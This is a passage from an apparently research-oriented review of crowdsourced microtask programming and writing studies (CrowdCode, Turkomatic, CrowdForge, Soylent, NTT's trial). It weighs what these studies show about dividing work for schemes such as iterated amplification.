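The sessions barely tested the mechanism for changing signatures. Workers changed two interfaces in one session and none in the other. Because the client's requirements stayed the same, the study also shows little about how a crowd would cope with the late changes that concerned Parnas and Naur.

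Both were feasibility studies with no comparison group. They show that programmers who know nothing about a project can write mostly working code for it in pieces of a few minutes. On average, participants in the 2018 study submitted their first microtask less than 15 minutes after logging in. One session is enough to show that such work is possible, or that a particular failure can happen. But these studies can't show whether a single developer would have finished the drawing program in five hours, or how much of the lost time came from dividing the work and how much from an unfamiliar website. LaToza and colleagues expected output per hour to be lower than in ordinary programming. Their aim was to gain contributions from people who would otherwise give none, and 11 of the 12 participants in the checkers study said that CrowdCode would make them more likely to contribute to an open source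 project, though saying so in a paid session is weak evidence that they would.

All the participants could already program, and each crowd worked on a problem small enough for one competent developer, so neither study shows whether a crowd can write a program that none of its members has the skill to write.

### Two readings of one description

The most persistent failure in the CrowdCode studies came from having one worker write a function and others write its tests, all from the same description. LaToza and colleagues hoped this would improve quality because the test writers would find problems the first worker had missed. They often did, but in many cases the problem was only that two people had understood the description differently.

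Participants in the drawing study filed 63 reports about faults in other people's work, and workers writing tests filed 43 of them. Many concerned vague or contradictory text. In one case, a worker had to check that a function returned "true" when a shape was "correctly well-formed", but nobody had defined "well-formed". In another, a test involved drawing a rectangle after an earlier rectangle, and a worker objected that the earlier shape mattered only for freehand lines. Other disagreements appeared only when CrowdCode ran the tests, after people had finished both the function and the tests.

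A failed test therefore did not prove that the function was wrong. The tests were also the crowd's interpretations of the description, and 13 of the 63 reports came from workers who were debugging a function and decided that the test was wrong. Only the client knew what the description was supposed to mean, but had no part in settling these disputes. The worker debugging the function had to choose between the two readings within ten minutes.

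A second failure was that incentives led workers to do their own tasks well in ways that made unnecessary work for others. A worker who planned the tests for a function only had to list them, and other workers then had to write each one. Reviewers rewarded thorough lists, so the planners wrote long ones. They could not see the function's code, which often did not exist yet, so they could not tell which of their cases would repeat each other. Workers ended up writing nearly six times as much test code as program code, and some of the tests were redundant.

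### A board for questions

LaToza and colleagues first tried to reduce the conflicts by helping workers talk to each other. For the 2015 study *Ask the Crowd*, they added a question board to CrowdCode. Anyone could post a question, link it to a function, answer it, vote on the answers or close the discussion. Workers saw questions about their current function at the top of the list.

Twenty students and professional developers then built the logic of a spreadsheet. They could come and go over 30 hours, which is closer to how a real crowd behaves than a single session with everyone present. They spent a combined 52 hours on 684 microtasks and wrote 353 lines of program code and 2,202 lines of tests.

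Workers posted 26 questions on the board. Some concerned choices that affected many functions, such as what should happen to formulas when a user inserts or deletes cells. Workers used others to announce decisions they believed the crowd had made. The board had some of the effect its designers wanted. Several workers checked code against the decisions on it, and one reviewer rejected a test by citing a discussion.

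LaToza and colleagues found two reasons why asking questions did not help more. The first was delay. On average, only 2.3 workers were online at once. A quarter of the questions received an answer within five minutes, but more than half waited over an hour, and workers had only ten minutes for each microtask. Workers who needed an answer usually had to decide alone, and some then posted their own decision as the answer. Later workers could benefit from the discussion, though it often came too late for the person who had asked.

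Instant answers would not have solved the other problem. People writing functions and people writing tests continued to interpret descriptions very differently, and most never asked about them because they did not realize there was anything to ask. A place to write down shared assumptions helps only if workers notice they are making them. The workers discovered the conflict when the tests failed, and then often had to redo much of their work. Naur's second team had similarly overlooked facilities that its documents described at length.

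One participant suggested adding a project manager who could act as a benevolent dictator. The researchers had avoided this because they wanted the crowd to make its own decisions and could not count on any one person being online.

### One worker for each behavior

The second response was to divide the work by behavior, meaning one thing a function should do in a particular situation. In *Crowdsourced Behavior-Driven Development*, Aghayi, LaToza and colleagues (2021) gave all the work on a behavior to a single worker. The worker reads the function's description, picks a behavior nobody has dealt with yet, writes a test for it, then writes the code and fixes it until the test passes. For a function that adds an item to a to-do list, one behavior might be to store the item, and another to refuse an item with no text.

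This addresses both failures. The same person interprets the description for the test and for the code, so the two don't rest on different readings of it. Anyone who thinks of a test must also write it, which discourages long lists of redundant tests. CrowdCode had separated these jobs so that more people could work at once, and the new arrangement gave up some of that parallel work to reduce conflicts.

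Nine workers used the method to build a small service for storing to-do lists. Unlike the functions in CrowdCode, theirs could save and retrieve data. They completed 350 microtasks and implemented 13 functions. The researchers found four defects, and 27 of 34 behaviors were correct. The client still decided what the service should offer and how other programs would communicate with it. Workers who found a problem with a signature had to send it back to the client.

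The new division can hide misunderstandings, and these results cannot measure how often. In CrowdCode, a misunderstanding was often discovered because another worker had read the description differently. A worker who writes both the test and the code will put the same misunderstanding into each, and the test will pass. Another worker may still notice the mistake, for example when adding a behavior to the same function that conflicts with the first. Otherwise, it stays hidden until the client uses the service. Fewer failed tests may therefore mean that workers misunderstood less, or only that they noticed fewer of their misunderstandings.

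Aghayi and colleagues also had no comparison group, so their study cannot show whether their method works better than CrowdCode's or than ordinary programming. Aghayi's overview, *Large-Scale Microtask Programming* (2020), reports two further studies of microtasks. One was a controlled experiment in which 28 developers worked on either microtasks or ordinary programming tasks, and the other was a project with the telecommunications company NTT.

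## Controlled experiments comparing microtasks with undivided work

Aghayi and LaToza's experiment had the comparison group that the CrowdCode studies lacked. They randomly assigned developers to work alone or in a crowd of seven, and gave everyone the same amount of time to write the same program. Of the 33 participants, 28 stayed to the end, 14 working alone and 14 in two crowds. They had a median of four years' programming experience, and all had used JavaScript, the language of the experiment, for at least six months.

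The program was the part of an online shop that runs on a server and answers requests from other programs. The researchers described it in nine sections. Developers working alone received these as nine "issues", or entries in a project's task list. They could do the issues in any order, chose their own programming tools, and added their code to an existing codebase of 2,035 lines. The crowds received the same nine descriptions through the later microtask system, which gives all the work on a behavior to one person. Crowd members saw only one function at a time, had 15 minutes for each microtask, and reviewed each other's work.

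Everyone had 205 minutes to program. The researchers then ran their own 39 tests, which no participant had seen, one for each behavior the program should have. Four JavaScript developers also rated each program from 1 to 5 for clarity, simplicity and consistency, without knowing which group had written it.

| Average result | Lone developer | Crowd of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes until a person's first line of code | 52 | 39 |
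| Minutes until a person's first finished task | 164 | 44 |
| Lines of code in that first task | 51 | 7 |
| Correct behaviors, out of 39 | 5.28 | 29.5 |
| Correct behaviors per developer-hour | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Lines of program code | 115 | 275 |
| Lines of tests | 0.4 | 775 |
| Panel's quality score | 3.3 | 3.7 |

A crowd produced about 5.6 times as many correct behaviors as a lone developer (29.5 divided by 5.28). The paper gives this ratio as 5.7 in its results and 5.76 in its abstract, perhaps because someone divided the rounded percentages, 75 and 13. Its summary table also swaps the crowds' and lone developers' times for the first finished task, so the crowds look almost four times slower instead of faster. The abstract and main text give these times correctly.

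### Where a fifth of the output went

Seven crowd members did the work of 5.6 lone developers, or about 80 percent as much per person. The paper puts the loss at 25 percent, but it calculates this from the rounded rates of 1.2 and 1.6.

Some of the loss came from the time people spent between microtasks. Crowd members spent an average of 83 minutes implementing behaviors and 34 minutes reviewing. They spent the rest of their time on other activities, including skipping microtasks, answering questions, reading messages and taking breaks. A crowd member worked on about 32 microtasks during the session, while a lone developer worked on two or three issues.

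Crowd members also replaced much of each other's code, and only 54 percent of what they submitted remained at the end. Measured at submission, they completed 2.3 behaviors an hour, compared with 1.6 for the lone developers, though the difference was not statistically significant. Some of the fall from 2.3 to 1.2 probably reflects working code that later contributors broke or replaced. But there is no figure comparable to the 54 percent for the lone developers, who presumably rewrote some of their own code too. Replacing code can also improve it, and reviewers had rejected 89 of the 224 contributions they looked at.

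The same experiment has led to opposite conclusions about productivity, depending on the measure used. *Large-Scale Microtask Programming*, which appeared two years before the full paper, reported that microtasks had raised both code quality and individual productivity. The full paper found no significant difference in quality and lower productivity. Crowd members still look more productive when measured by lines of code, because three-quarters of their lines were tests.

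The panel's scores are mild evidence that people who see one function at a time can still write a coherent program. The crowds scored 3.6 for consistency, against 3.5 for the lone developers. The gap was widest for clarity, at 3.8 against 3.2. For the overall score, the paper reports a p-value of 0.09, which is roughly what a one-sided test would give. A two-sided test, the usual choice when either group could have scored higher, would give about 0.2.

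A 275-line program that the researchers had already divided into nine parts leaves little room for incoherence. The groups' rules also differed in ways unrelated to task size. The system required crowd members to write tests and review each other's code, while tests were optional for the lone developers, and only one of the 14 wrote any. Testing and review alone might account for a slightly higher score.

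### Why newcomers started faster

Newcomers to the crowds finished a first microtask in 44 minutes, while newcomers working on issues took 164 minutes to finish a first issue. Much of that difference comes from the size of the tasks, since a first microtask contained seven lines of code, three of them tests, and a first issue contained 51. Crowd members also tended to skip hard microtasks until they found a simple one, such as checking for an unusual input. The time until the first line of code is a fairer comparison, and by that measure the crowds were only 13 minutes faster.

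The crowd had that lead even though the lone developers were using familiar tools. Crowd members spent 13 minutes learning the microtask website, and several found its many new concepts overwhelming. Meanwhile, the lone developers were copying the project to a computer, installing the other software it needed and reading its files to see how it was organized.

Both groups had to store data in Firebase, an online database, and the researchers gave them a few ready-made functions for doing so. Lone developers could look inside these functions, and they spent time reading about how Firebase worked, although they didn't need to know this to finish their tasks. Crowd members could see only the functions' names, inputs and outputs, and didn't have this problem. This illustrates Parnas's argument on a small scale, because someone who understood the database had hidden its details behind a good interface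 and crowd members didn't need to see them.

But a company could hide the database from ordinary developers just as easily, and could also give them a programming environment with everything already installed. Aghayi and LaToza point out that several commercial services now offer such environments. The experiment changed task size, tools, visible code and testing rules all at once, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

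The lone developers were also at a disadvantage because they worked over a remote connection to the researchers' laptop, while the crowd members used their own computers. Some of the lone developers' keyboard shortcuts failed over the connection, and two developers had to change connection software halfway through.

### Seven people against one

Seven people can be expected to write more code than one. The experiment did not compare the crowd with an ordinary team of seven, which is the comparison a manager needs when choosing how to organize seven developers.

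At the lone developers' average rate, seven people would have completed 37 of the 39 behaviors if they had duplicated no work and lost no time to coordination. That is a rough upper bound, because a real team would do worse for the reasons Brooks gave. But the job came in nine separate issues, which seven people could have divided up in a few minutes. They would have beaten the crowds if they had lost less than a fifth of their output to coordination.

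The session's limits affect the comparison in both directions. The crowds had completed three-quarters of the behaviors and may have been running out of easy ones, which would make them look less productive than they were. A lone developer typically finished a first issue only an hour before the session ended. In a project lasting weeks, the hours spent learning the code would matter much less, and the lone developers' hourly output would probably rise more than the crowds'.

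The study also had only two crowds. Members of each crowd worked on the same program and depended on each other's code, so their results are not 14 independent measurements, although the paper's test of behaviors per hour treats them as if they were. A third crowd with one careless or unusually good member could have changed the averages considerably.

All participants wrote new code to a fixed description, so this experiment, like the CrowdCode studies, could not test how crowds handle later changes. Aghayi and LaToza note that existing microtask systems offer no way to divide maintenance work.

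### Dividing a task that one person then does alone

One way to separate the effect of splitting a task from the effect of adding people is to give all the pieces to the same person. Cheng, Teevan and colleagues, in *Break It Down* (2015), did this with 110 paid online workers and three kinds of task. Each worker did one kind of task, both whole and in pieces:

| Task | Workers | Whole version | Divided version |
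|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 42 | Add up ten prices on a receipt | Add one price at a time to a running total |
| Sorting | 28 | Put seven lines of numbers in order by how many odd numbers each contains | Compare two lines at a time |
| Transcription | 40 | Write down 30 seconds of an audiobook | Write down five short clips, cut at pauses in the speech |

Workers made fewer errors with the divided versions of all three tasks. In the paper's statistical model, about 10 percent of receipt totals were wrong when people added the prices all at once, and about 5 percent when they added them one by one. The divided versions generally took longer, except for transcription, where workers given the whole recording already stopped and started it themselves. On average, 77 percent of workers preferred the divided version and rated it less demanding.

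Cheng and colleagues also interrupted some of the work with simple arithmetic problems, about every ten seconds. The interruptions seemed to slow people down on whole tasks but not on divided ones, probably because someone doing short pieces is never far from a natural stopping point. However, the evidence for this difference was weak.

Their explanation for the lower error rate is that the divided version made people write down steps they would otherwise have kept in their heads. It also imposed a good method on workers who might have chosen a worse one. Factored cognition also relies on written steps, and the experiment is evidence that these can help even people who could do the whole task.

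It is weaker evidence about software, because Cheng and colleagues picked tasks that divide easily and have clear right answers. In the arithmetic task, the running total is all a worker needs to know about the earlier steps. Comparing two lines of numbers requires no knowledge of the other five. Christiano and colleagues' shuffling puzzle divides just as easily. A programmer can't summarize the first half of a program in one number, and a function can match its own description and still be wrong for the program. Each worker also did all the pieces, so nobody had to guess what someone else had assumed. Cheng and colleagues caution that many complex tasks have no obvious structure to divide along.

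An earlier experiment tried something similar with a programming task whose parts do depend on each other. In *Reducing the Barriers to Writing Verified Specifications*, Schiller and Ernst (2012) asked freelancers to write formal specifications for an existing Java program. These are statements about what must be true before and after each method (a function belonging to a larger unit of code) runs. A program called a checker can then try to prove that the code satisfies them. The main part of the Java program had only 49 lines but needed 23 statements.

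Some freelancers worked on the whole program with an ordinary tool. Others used VeriWeb, a website that presented the job as a series of small problems, each about a single method. If someone specified that a method's input must not be missing, VeriWeb checked every method that called it and reopened only those where the proof now failed. Freelancers could therefore see when a change to one method broke another, as long as the checker could detect the problem.

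The eight freelancers who finished with VeriWeb took less time and cost less on average than the six who finished with the ordinary tool, but neither difference was statistically significant. Both became significant when Schiller and Ernst excluded one user of the ordinary tool, an American with 14 years' experience who charged only $9 an hour, but this is weak evidence because they made the exclusion after seeing the results. Three people dropped out of the ordinary-tool group and one out of the VeriWeb group, which may have hidden part of VeriWeb's advantage if those who left were the ones struggling. VeriWeb also had other helpful features, such as counterexamples to false statements, so the division into small problems may not explain the whole difference.

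VeriWeb had the most trouble with conditions that must hold for an object at all times, whichever method is using it. Finding them means thinking about all the methods together. Users could not write these conditions directly. Instead, VeriWeb looked for statements that users had already established for at least half of the relevant methods, then asked whether they held everywhere. Schiller and Ernst called this "far from perfect" and recommended that the program's original developer write any difficult conditions. Checking by machine that the parts fitted together did not remove the need for someone who could see the whole program.

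When two pairs of students shared the work through VeriWeb, one poor performer could seriously disrupt their partner's progress.

Results for writing are similarly mixed. A Carnegie Mellon University study compared CrowdForge, a system that divides an article into jobs such as outlining, collecting facts and writing paragraphs, with eight people who each wrote alone. Fifteen readers rated the crowd's articles higher, and the quality of those articles varied less. But the crowd's articles were about two-thirds longer, which may have impressed the readers, and an encyclopedia-style article can work even when its paragraphs barely refer to each other. Two of the researchers behind *Break It Down* later built a system for dividing up a report among colleagues. Teevan, Iqbal and von Veh acknowledged in *Supporting Collaborative Writing with Microtasks* (2016) that somebody still had to reorder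 the paragraphs and smooth the text outside the system to make the whole consistent.

### Design work that nobody counted

In the shop experiment, the researchers did the design themselves before the timed work began, so the results don't include the time it took. They decided what the program should do, divided it into nine parts and described each part in more detail than developers usually get, down to the handling of particular error messages. They also wrote each function's signature for the crowds.

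Both groups benefited from most of that work. The lone developers also received nine well-described pieces rather than an undivided problem. The experiment therefore compares medium-sized pieces with very small ones, after someone competent had made the most important divisions. It provides little evidence of how either group would have managed with a one-page request for an online shop.

Any extra preparation for the crowds should count against them. Based on the published figures, a lone developer working at the average rate would need about 19 hours to complete 29.5 behaviors. A crowd needed less than three and a half hours, so it would finish 15 to 16 hours sooner. The crowd would no longer finish first if one person had to spend more than about two working days on preparation that only the crowd required. Even before counting preparation, the crowd used more labor, with 24 person-hours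 against 19.

Writing the signatures of a few functions would take less than two days. Preparing a larger program could take much longer. At NTT, two people spent two weeks on requirements and design for a crowd of six. Aghayi and LaToza caution that those two weeks include design work any project would need, so not all of it is extra work created by using a crowd. They conclude that nobody can yet measure the extra work accurately. Aghayi's thesis proposal, also called *Large-Scale Microtask Programming*, argues that a system cannot grow very large if one person with a view of the whole project has to write every microtask.

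The other comparisons also leave out the effort of dividing the work. Cheng and colleagues chose where to cut each task, and Schiller and Ernst designed the rules for choosing which problems to reopen. The issue also arises in the timed comparison of flash teams, where experts follow a workflow prepared for them. An experiment that leaves out this effort can still show whether the pieces are workable, but not whether dividing the work was worthwhile.

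The evidence suggests that strangers who see one function at a time can complete most of a small, new program, provided somebody competent has divided it and the workers test and review what they produce. Each worker may produce around a fifth less than with undivided work, but the code is not noticeably worse. For tasks that divide cleanly, working in pieces can even reduce mistakes.

Iterated amplification needs more than this, because no experimenter prepares the pieces at every level. The experiments are most relevant to the workers at the bottom of the question tree, who receive questions that somebody else has already broken down. Everyone above them would have to prepare the pieces, as Aghayi and LaToza did before their participants arrived.

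## Trials in which crowd workers planned the work themselves

Around 2011, several research groups let crowd workers divide a task as well as solve the parts. They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks, usually for a few cents each. These trials come closer to amplification than any other research on crowds, although in most of them the researchers did some of the dividing themselves.

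### Split it or solve it

Turkomatic, which Kulkarni, Can and Hartmann introduced in 2011 and developed further in 2012, left the most to the crowd. The requester, who wants the work done and pays for it, types a request in ordinary language. Turkomatic then applies one procedure to the request and to every task that comes out of it:

1. A worker judges whether the task is simple enough for one person to do at the price offered.
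2. If it is, a worker does it.
3. If it isn't, a worker splits it into smaller tasks, and each of these goes back to step 1.
4. When all the parts have answers, another worker merges them into an answer to the task they came from.
5. Other workers check what the crowd has produced along the way.

The last merge produces the answer to the original request. CrowdCode created its microtasks by fixed rules, but here the workers wrote them, as they would in a question tree or its unlimited version, HCH.

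The procedure might never finish. Suppose workers split a fraction s of the tasks they see, always into b parts, however small the task already is. If sb is less than 1, the average number of tasks in the whole tree is

$$\frac{1}{1-sb}$$

If each split produces five subtasks, the tree of tasks averages 4 tasks when workers split 15 percent of the tasks they see, and 20 when they split 19 percent. At 20 percent the average is infinite. Tasks normally get easier as people split them, which keeps the tree small. But a vague subtask such as "do the research" may be no easier than the task it came from, and a circular one only restates that task.

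A plan can also leave out something the requester wanted. *Crowdsourcing General Computation* (Zhang, Horvitz and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of planning a weekend in Seattle for a family with a dog. If the first worker splits this into hotels, restaurants and sights and forgets the dog, the workers who take on those parts can do them well and still produce a trip the family can't take. A checker who sees only the hotel task and a list of good hotels has no reason to reject the list.

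Kulkarni and colleagues found that crowds who planned without supervision were only partly successful. Results were substantially better when requesters watched the plan as it grew, rewrote tasks and asked for new answers. Requesters may have been better than the workers at dividing a task, or they may simply have known details that the request left out. In the second case, a fuller request might have helped as much as a more skilled planner.

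Zhang and colleagues wanted to give workers the same choice between solving a task and splitting it further, and they tested the first step of this process. Each worker saw the suggestions so far, then added one way to help someone whose loved one had Lou Gehrig's disease. Some suggestions were ready to act on, such as reading a particular book. Others, such as "research the disease", still needed splitting. Zhang and colleagues only proposed the later steps, in which workers would split these suggestions further and combine the results.

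Zhang and colleagues also had workers solve a sliding-tile puzzle by making one move each. Each move is easy, but a worker who doesn't know what the last person was trying to do may undo that person's move, and the puzzle can keep returning to the same positions. The researchers showed each worker the previous move and a short explanation of it. In one case, a worker noticed a promising sequence of moves and described it to the next person. The researchers thought the puzzle would otherwise have taken many more moves, though they reported no comparison.

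### Outlines by the crowd

CrowdForge, the Carnegie Mellon system for dividing up articles, also let workers plan, but only within a structure borrowed from MapReduce, a method for spreading a computation over many machines. In the "partition" step, a worker divided the task. In the "map" step, workers handled each part separately, and in the "reduce" step, a worker combined their results.

For an encyclopedia article about New York City, one worker wrote an outline with headings such as "Attractions". For each heading, several workers then supplied one fact each, with a link to its source. Another worker turned the facts under a heading into a paragraph, and the software placed the paragraphs one after another. The researchers had separated collecting facts from writing because they thought a whole paragraph was too much to ask of people who expected to spend a minute or two on a task.

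The crowd wrote five articles this way. On average, an article had about five headings, took 36 tasks and cost $3.26. The eight lone authors in the comparison received $3.05 each. The crowd's articles scored an average of 4.01 out of 5, the lone authors' articles 3.75, and the Simple English Wikipedia article on New York 3.95. The difference between the crowd and the lone authors was only just statistically significant.

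One of the five outlines was bad, and it damaged everything that workers built on it. The researchers then tested a remedy on a different subject, the Gulf of Mexico oil spill. Twenty workers wrote outlines, and 20 others each received three of these and combined the best elements into a new one, without adding anything. When other workers compared an original outline with a merged one, they chose the merged one 61 percent of the time. Merging also eliminated the worst outlines. Every merged outline won more than 35 percent of its comparisons, while seven of the originals did not.

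This repair would add only three tasks (two more outlines and one merge) to the 36 that an article already takes. However, the workers judged only the outlines, so the experiment doesn't show how much better the finished articles would have been.

CrowdForge also produced a table comparing cars for a suburban family with two children. One worker listed what the family should care about, such as safety, and another listed cars. Others collected facts for each cell and summarized them in a sentence. The table took 54 tasks and cost $3.70. The researchers could not get anyone to make a similar table alone, even for more money than the group had received. One person could certainly have made it, so dividing the work probably overcame an unwillingness to spend that much time rather than a lack of skill.

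In both cases, the researchers chose the form of the plan before any worker saw the task. An article would consist of headings, facts and paragraphs, and a car comparison would be a grid. Workers filled in the headings, the criteria and the names of the cars. Unlike Turkomatic, CrowdForge also could not keep splitting a task until the pieces were small enough, because whoever set up the task had to specify each stage in advance.

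Choosing the form took a lot of work in a harder task, in which the researchers wanted the crowd to turn a scientific paper about popularity in an online music market into a newspaper article. They thought the method might fail. Two professional journalists helped them identify the usual parts of such an article, including an opening, an account of what the scientists did and a quotation from an expert. The researchers then designed a separate procedure for each part, in some cases after several attempts. The final plan had 31 kinds of subtask, and workers submitted 262 pieces of work for about $100.

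The first request for an opening gave workers the whole paper and asked for the one thing a general reader needed to know, which was too much for them. They did better when given only the paper's abstract and an example that paired another abstract with a good opening based on it. Four judges, including a professional journalist and the paper's first author, rated the openings between 1.25 and 6.25 out of 7. Descriptions of the research did worse, with ratings from 1.8 to 4.4.

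The openings and descriptions all left out one important finding, that it was very hard to predict which songs would become popular. The first author said that many professional reporters had missed it too, so dividing the work may not have caused the omission. The journalist thought that reporters and scientists might care about different findings.

### A fixed division for editing

Workers did no planning in Soylent, a crowd-powered editing system. Bernstein, Little and colleagues (2010) designed its sequence of finding, fixing and verifying after dozens of experiments on Mechanical Turk. They found that about 30 percent of the work on open-ended editing tasks was poor.

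Some workers did as little as possible. One received a high-school essay full of mistakes and corrected a single character. Others did too much. One worker who was asked to reword a phrase put ten alternatives for the same adjective into one sentence. Workers also introduced new mistakes, and one edited a text so that it called the novel *Of Mice and Men* a film.

The three stages limit the harm any one worker can do. The first group only marks passages that need work, so a lazy worker cannot decide alone that one correction is enough. The second group suggests changes to those passages, and the third rejects bad suggestions. Because the stages are the same for every paragraph, Bernstein and colleagues had to design the division of work only once.

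Editing suits a fixed division of work because most corrections are local. Someone who fixes a verb on page 2 rarely causes a problem on page 9, and a voter can usually judge the change by reading the sentence. Soylent's shortening tool could typically remove 15 to 30 percent of a paragraph in one pass by cutting repetition and unnecessary words. Bernstein and colleagues left it to the writer to remove whole arguments or sections, since this requires knowing whether the rest of the document depends on them.

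Another part of Soylent let writers describe their own tasks for the crowd, such as finding a suitable picture for each paragraph, so the writers had to do some of the planning. The request form showed how the task would look to a worker and had a prompt to add an example. Writers could also try the request on one paragraph before paying for the rest. They knew exactly what they wanted, but Bernstein and colleagues added these aids to keep them from spending money on a faulty request.

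### Partial designs for a traffic simulator

Software design is much less local than editing. In *An Experiment in Microtask Crowdsourcing Software Design*, López (2015) tried to divide it with a morphological chart, a table engineers use to compare possible designs. Each row is a decision, such as how users of a traffic simulator will draw roads, and the cells in that row are the options. A designer completes the design by choosing one option from each row, all compatible with one another.

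A crowd could find the decisions, propose options for them or assemble a design. López tested only the second of these, because one person has trouble thinking of many options and many people can easily work on them separately. The researchers listed 30 decisions from complete designs for the simulator by professional software designers, and used eight of them, four about the user interface and four about the internal code. Each worker received one decision, with four requirements, and could propose up to five options.

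Many workers struggled even though the work had already been divided for them. In the first of four experiments, 282 people passed a short test of relevant knowledge and began the task, but 69 percent of them gave up. Many who left comments said the task was unclear or too hard. López accepted 641 proposals across the four experiments. In each experiment, between 19 and 33 percent of the proposals were of reasonable quality and met at least three of the four requirements. In one of the experiments on internal code, 46 of 158 proposals met none of the requirements.

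The crowd was better at producing variety. When workers could not see each other's proposals, they came up with at least ten different approaches to every decision. Most workers who made several proposals offered variations on a single idea, so the variety came from having many people. *Toward microtask crowdsourcing software design work* (2016), an early account of the project's work on a user interface, also reported a broad range of ideas and very uneven quality.

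Showing workers earlier proposals helped less than López had hoped. One task was to design a way for users to build a road map, but some workers drew a map instead. When workers could see earlier proposals for the interface, the first six all made this mistake. The seventh introduced new approaches, and later workers began to adopt them. Across the interface tasks, average quality was 0.9 points lower on a seven-point scale than when workers could not see each other's proposals. Quality on the internal code tasks did not change significantly. Passing on context can therefore spread a misunderstanding as easily as a good idea, at least when nobody filters what the next worker sees.

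Nobody tested whether the partial designs would combine. The four interface decisions attracted 11, 13, 10 and 14 approaches, which makes 20,020 possible designs. Many of the approaches were useless, but even five good ones for each decision would leave 625 combinations, and some of these would include approaches that clash. For example, one worker proposed that users describe the road map in text, which would fit badly with setting each traffic light while drawing its intersection. Only someone looking at several rows could notice such an integration error.

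In the slides *Crowd Design*, van der Hoek (2016) listed future work that included having a crowd find the decisions. The project had therefore tested only the middle step, after professionals had done the work before it and with the problem that followed still unsolved.

### Choosing subtasks and solving them

Solving subtasks and choosing them are different skills, and someone can have one without the other. A worker who solves a subtask needs to meet an objective that somebody else has stated, while one who chooses subtasks has to foresee what the parts will need from each other, describe them to strangers, and judge whether good answers to all of them would answer the original question. Many people can find a fact about New York's neighborhoods, but far fewer could have worked out how to divide a scientific paper so that strangers could report on it.

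The trials suggest that skill at dividing work was less common among crowd workers than skill at doing the resulting tasks, but the evidence is mostly indirect. Turkomatic's results improved when requesters intervened, but this may have been because they knew their own requests rather than because they were better at dividing work. In Soylent and the traffic simulator, the researchers divided the work themselves or used a division made by professionals, so neither trial tested whether workers could do it. None of these trials had the same workers both divide work and carry out the tasks, then compared how often they succeeded at each.

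CrowdForge's articles are evidence against the claim. Ordinary workers wrote the outlines, and four out of five were good enough to support a decent article. One poor outline in five is no worse than the 30 percent of open-ended edits that Bernstein and colleagues found to be poor, though five outlines are very few and the tasks were different. Good solutions were also scarce in the traffic simulator, where at least two-thirds of the proposals in each experiment fell short. Bad division may do more harm mainly because more work depends on it. A bad outline spoils the whole article and wastes the other 35 tasks, whereas a wrong fact spoils only a sentence or a paragraph.

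The successful trials also used familiar formats. Most people have seen an encyclopedia article and a table comparing products, so workers already knew what the parts should look like. Similarly, in Zhang and colleagues' sorting system, workers could choose whether to sort a list or split it first, but the ways of splitting it came from known sorting algorithms. The trials show that crowd workers can fill in a familiar plan, but they give little reason to think that the same workers could devise a good plan for an unfamiliar task. For software, a familiar plan may also be the wrong one. Parnas thought most programmers would divide his indexing program by processing step, an approach he argued against.

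Other researchers have made planning easier for crowds by isolating workers less. In one trip-planning system, everyone could see the whole itinerary and what it still needed, and crowds managed to meet requirements that applied to the entire trip. Chakraborti, Talamadupula and Kambhampati note that even primitive automated oversight makes crowds significantly better at planning tours and scheduling conferences. It's easy to write a program that detects overlapping activities or an overfull day, but much harder to write one that detects a missing question, and a worker in a question tree can't look at the whole plan to check for one.

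## Case studies of crowdsourced development in companies

Companies that have used crowds to develop real software have mostly kept the planning for their own staff. The Japanese telecommunications company NTT did so when it rebuilt a web application that about 50 people in one of its organizations used to manage the closing of accounts. *Can Microtask Programming Work in Industry?* (Saito, Iimura et al., 2020) describes the seven-week project and remains the fullest account of microtask programming outside a laboratory.

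NTT assigned a requirements engineer and a software engineer to the work full time. The requirements engineer spent the first week on the data model, the use cases and the screens. The software engineer then spent a week dividing the design into "micro-specifications", each small enough to be one microtask. Six employees at another site, all working on other projects, wrote and reviewed code when they had time. NTT had also invited a seventh employee, who never had time to take part. The six worked in two rounds, of three weeks and one week, and the software engineer tested the assembled program after each round.

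### What NTT gave the crowd

On the server, the crowd wrote the functions that web pages call to read or change records, while the engineer kept the database code. In the browser, the crowd wrote the visible components of each page. The engineer kept the "stores", which hold the data a page is currently using, and the "controllers", which connect that data to what the user does. Saito and colleagues explain that the engineer's parts required more knowledge of the data model. CrowdCode's designers similarly made the client supply all the data types.

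The crowd wrote 2,891 of the program's 7,948 lines, or 36 percent. Excluding the engineer's system tests, its share was 42 percent. The crowd wrote 78 percent of the server code but only 26 percent of the browser code, where the engineer also supplied templates and packages.

One server function, updateFinChecksheet, saves a user's changes to a checklist. The engineer divided it into three micro-specifications. The first required the function to convert the checklist's items into the database's format, save them and return "0". The second listed the kinds of invalid input that should cause an error, and the third covered what to do if saving failed. A worker chose a task from the list, wrote a test if the task was server code, wrote the code and submitted the work. A second worker reviewed the submission and either merged it into the program or rejected it.

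The crowd completed 50 microtasks in 66 submissions. Reviewers rejected 19 percent of the server submissions and 37 percent of the page component submissions. The average microtask was 58 lines long. Workers said that a server task took 20 to 60 minutes and that a page component sometimes took more than an hour. These microtasks were large compared with those in CrowdCode, which stopped workers after ten minutes.

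Workers needed about two and a half hours to get started. They spent half an hour in a meeting about the method and the rest reading instructions and setting up their computers. Nobody had to spend days learning how the accounting application worked, which was the main benefit NTT had hoped for.

### A test that failed after somebody else's change

One worker worried that code could stop working when a colleague implemented another micro-specification. Saito and colleagues give an example with two micro-specifications, A and B. Crowd Worker 1 implemented A and wrote a test that called the function with no input, and the test passed. B required callers to supply input, but Crowd Worker 1 was working only on A. When Crowd Worker 2 implemented B, the test for A failed.

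A worker who had read only the first part of the published specification of updateFinChecksheet could reasonably test the function with an empty checklist and expect it to return "0". The second part, however, requires an error if the checklist is empty.

The contradiction existed as soon as Crowd Worker 1 submitted the test, but nobody was in a good position to notice it. Crowd Worker 1 was concentrating on A, and a reviewer comparing the submission with A would have found nothing wrong. The engineer had written both specifications but not the test. The contradiction was discovered because the test stayed in the shared code and somebody ran it again after the function changed. If Crowd Worker 2 had run only the new tests for B, the contradiction would have stayed hidden until system testing.

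A worker had to read both A and B to know that Crowd Worker 2's code was right and that the failed test, which Crowd Worker 1 had written earlier, was wrong. The order of the work also mattered. If somebody had implemented B first, the test would have failed immediately, and Crowd Worker 1 could have corrected it before submitting. Another worker complained that the microtasks had no specified order, even though one could affect how to do the next.

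Rerunning old tests would not catch every such conflict. In updateFinChecksheet, every item has a status of "0", "1" or "2". If one worker's page displayed "1" as "approved" and another's function saved "1" to mean "pending", both could pass their own tests, like the drawing functions that worked in pixels and millimeters.

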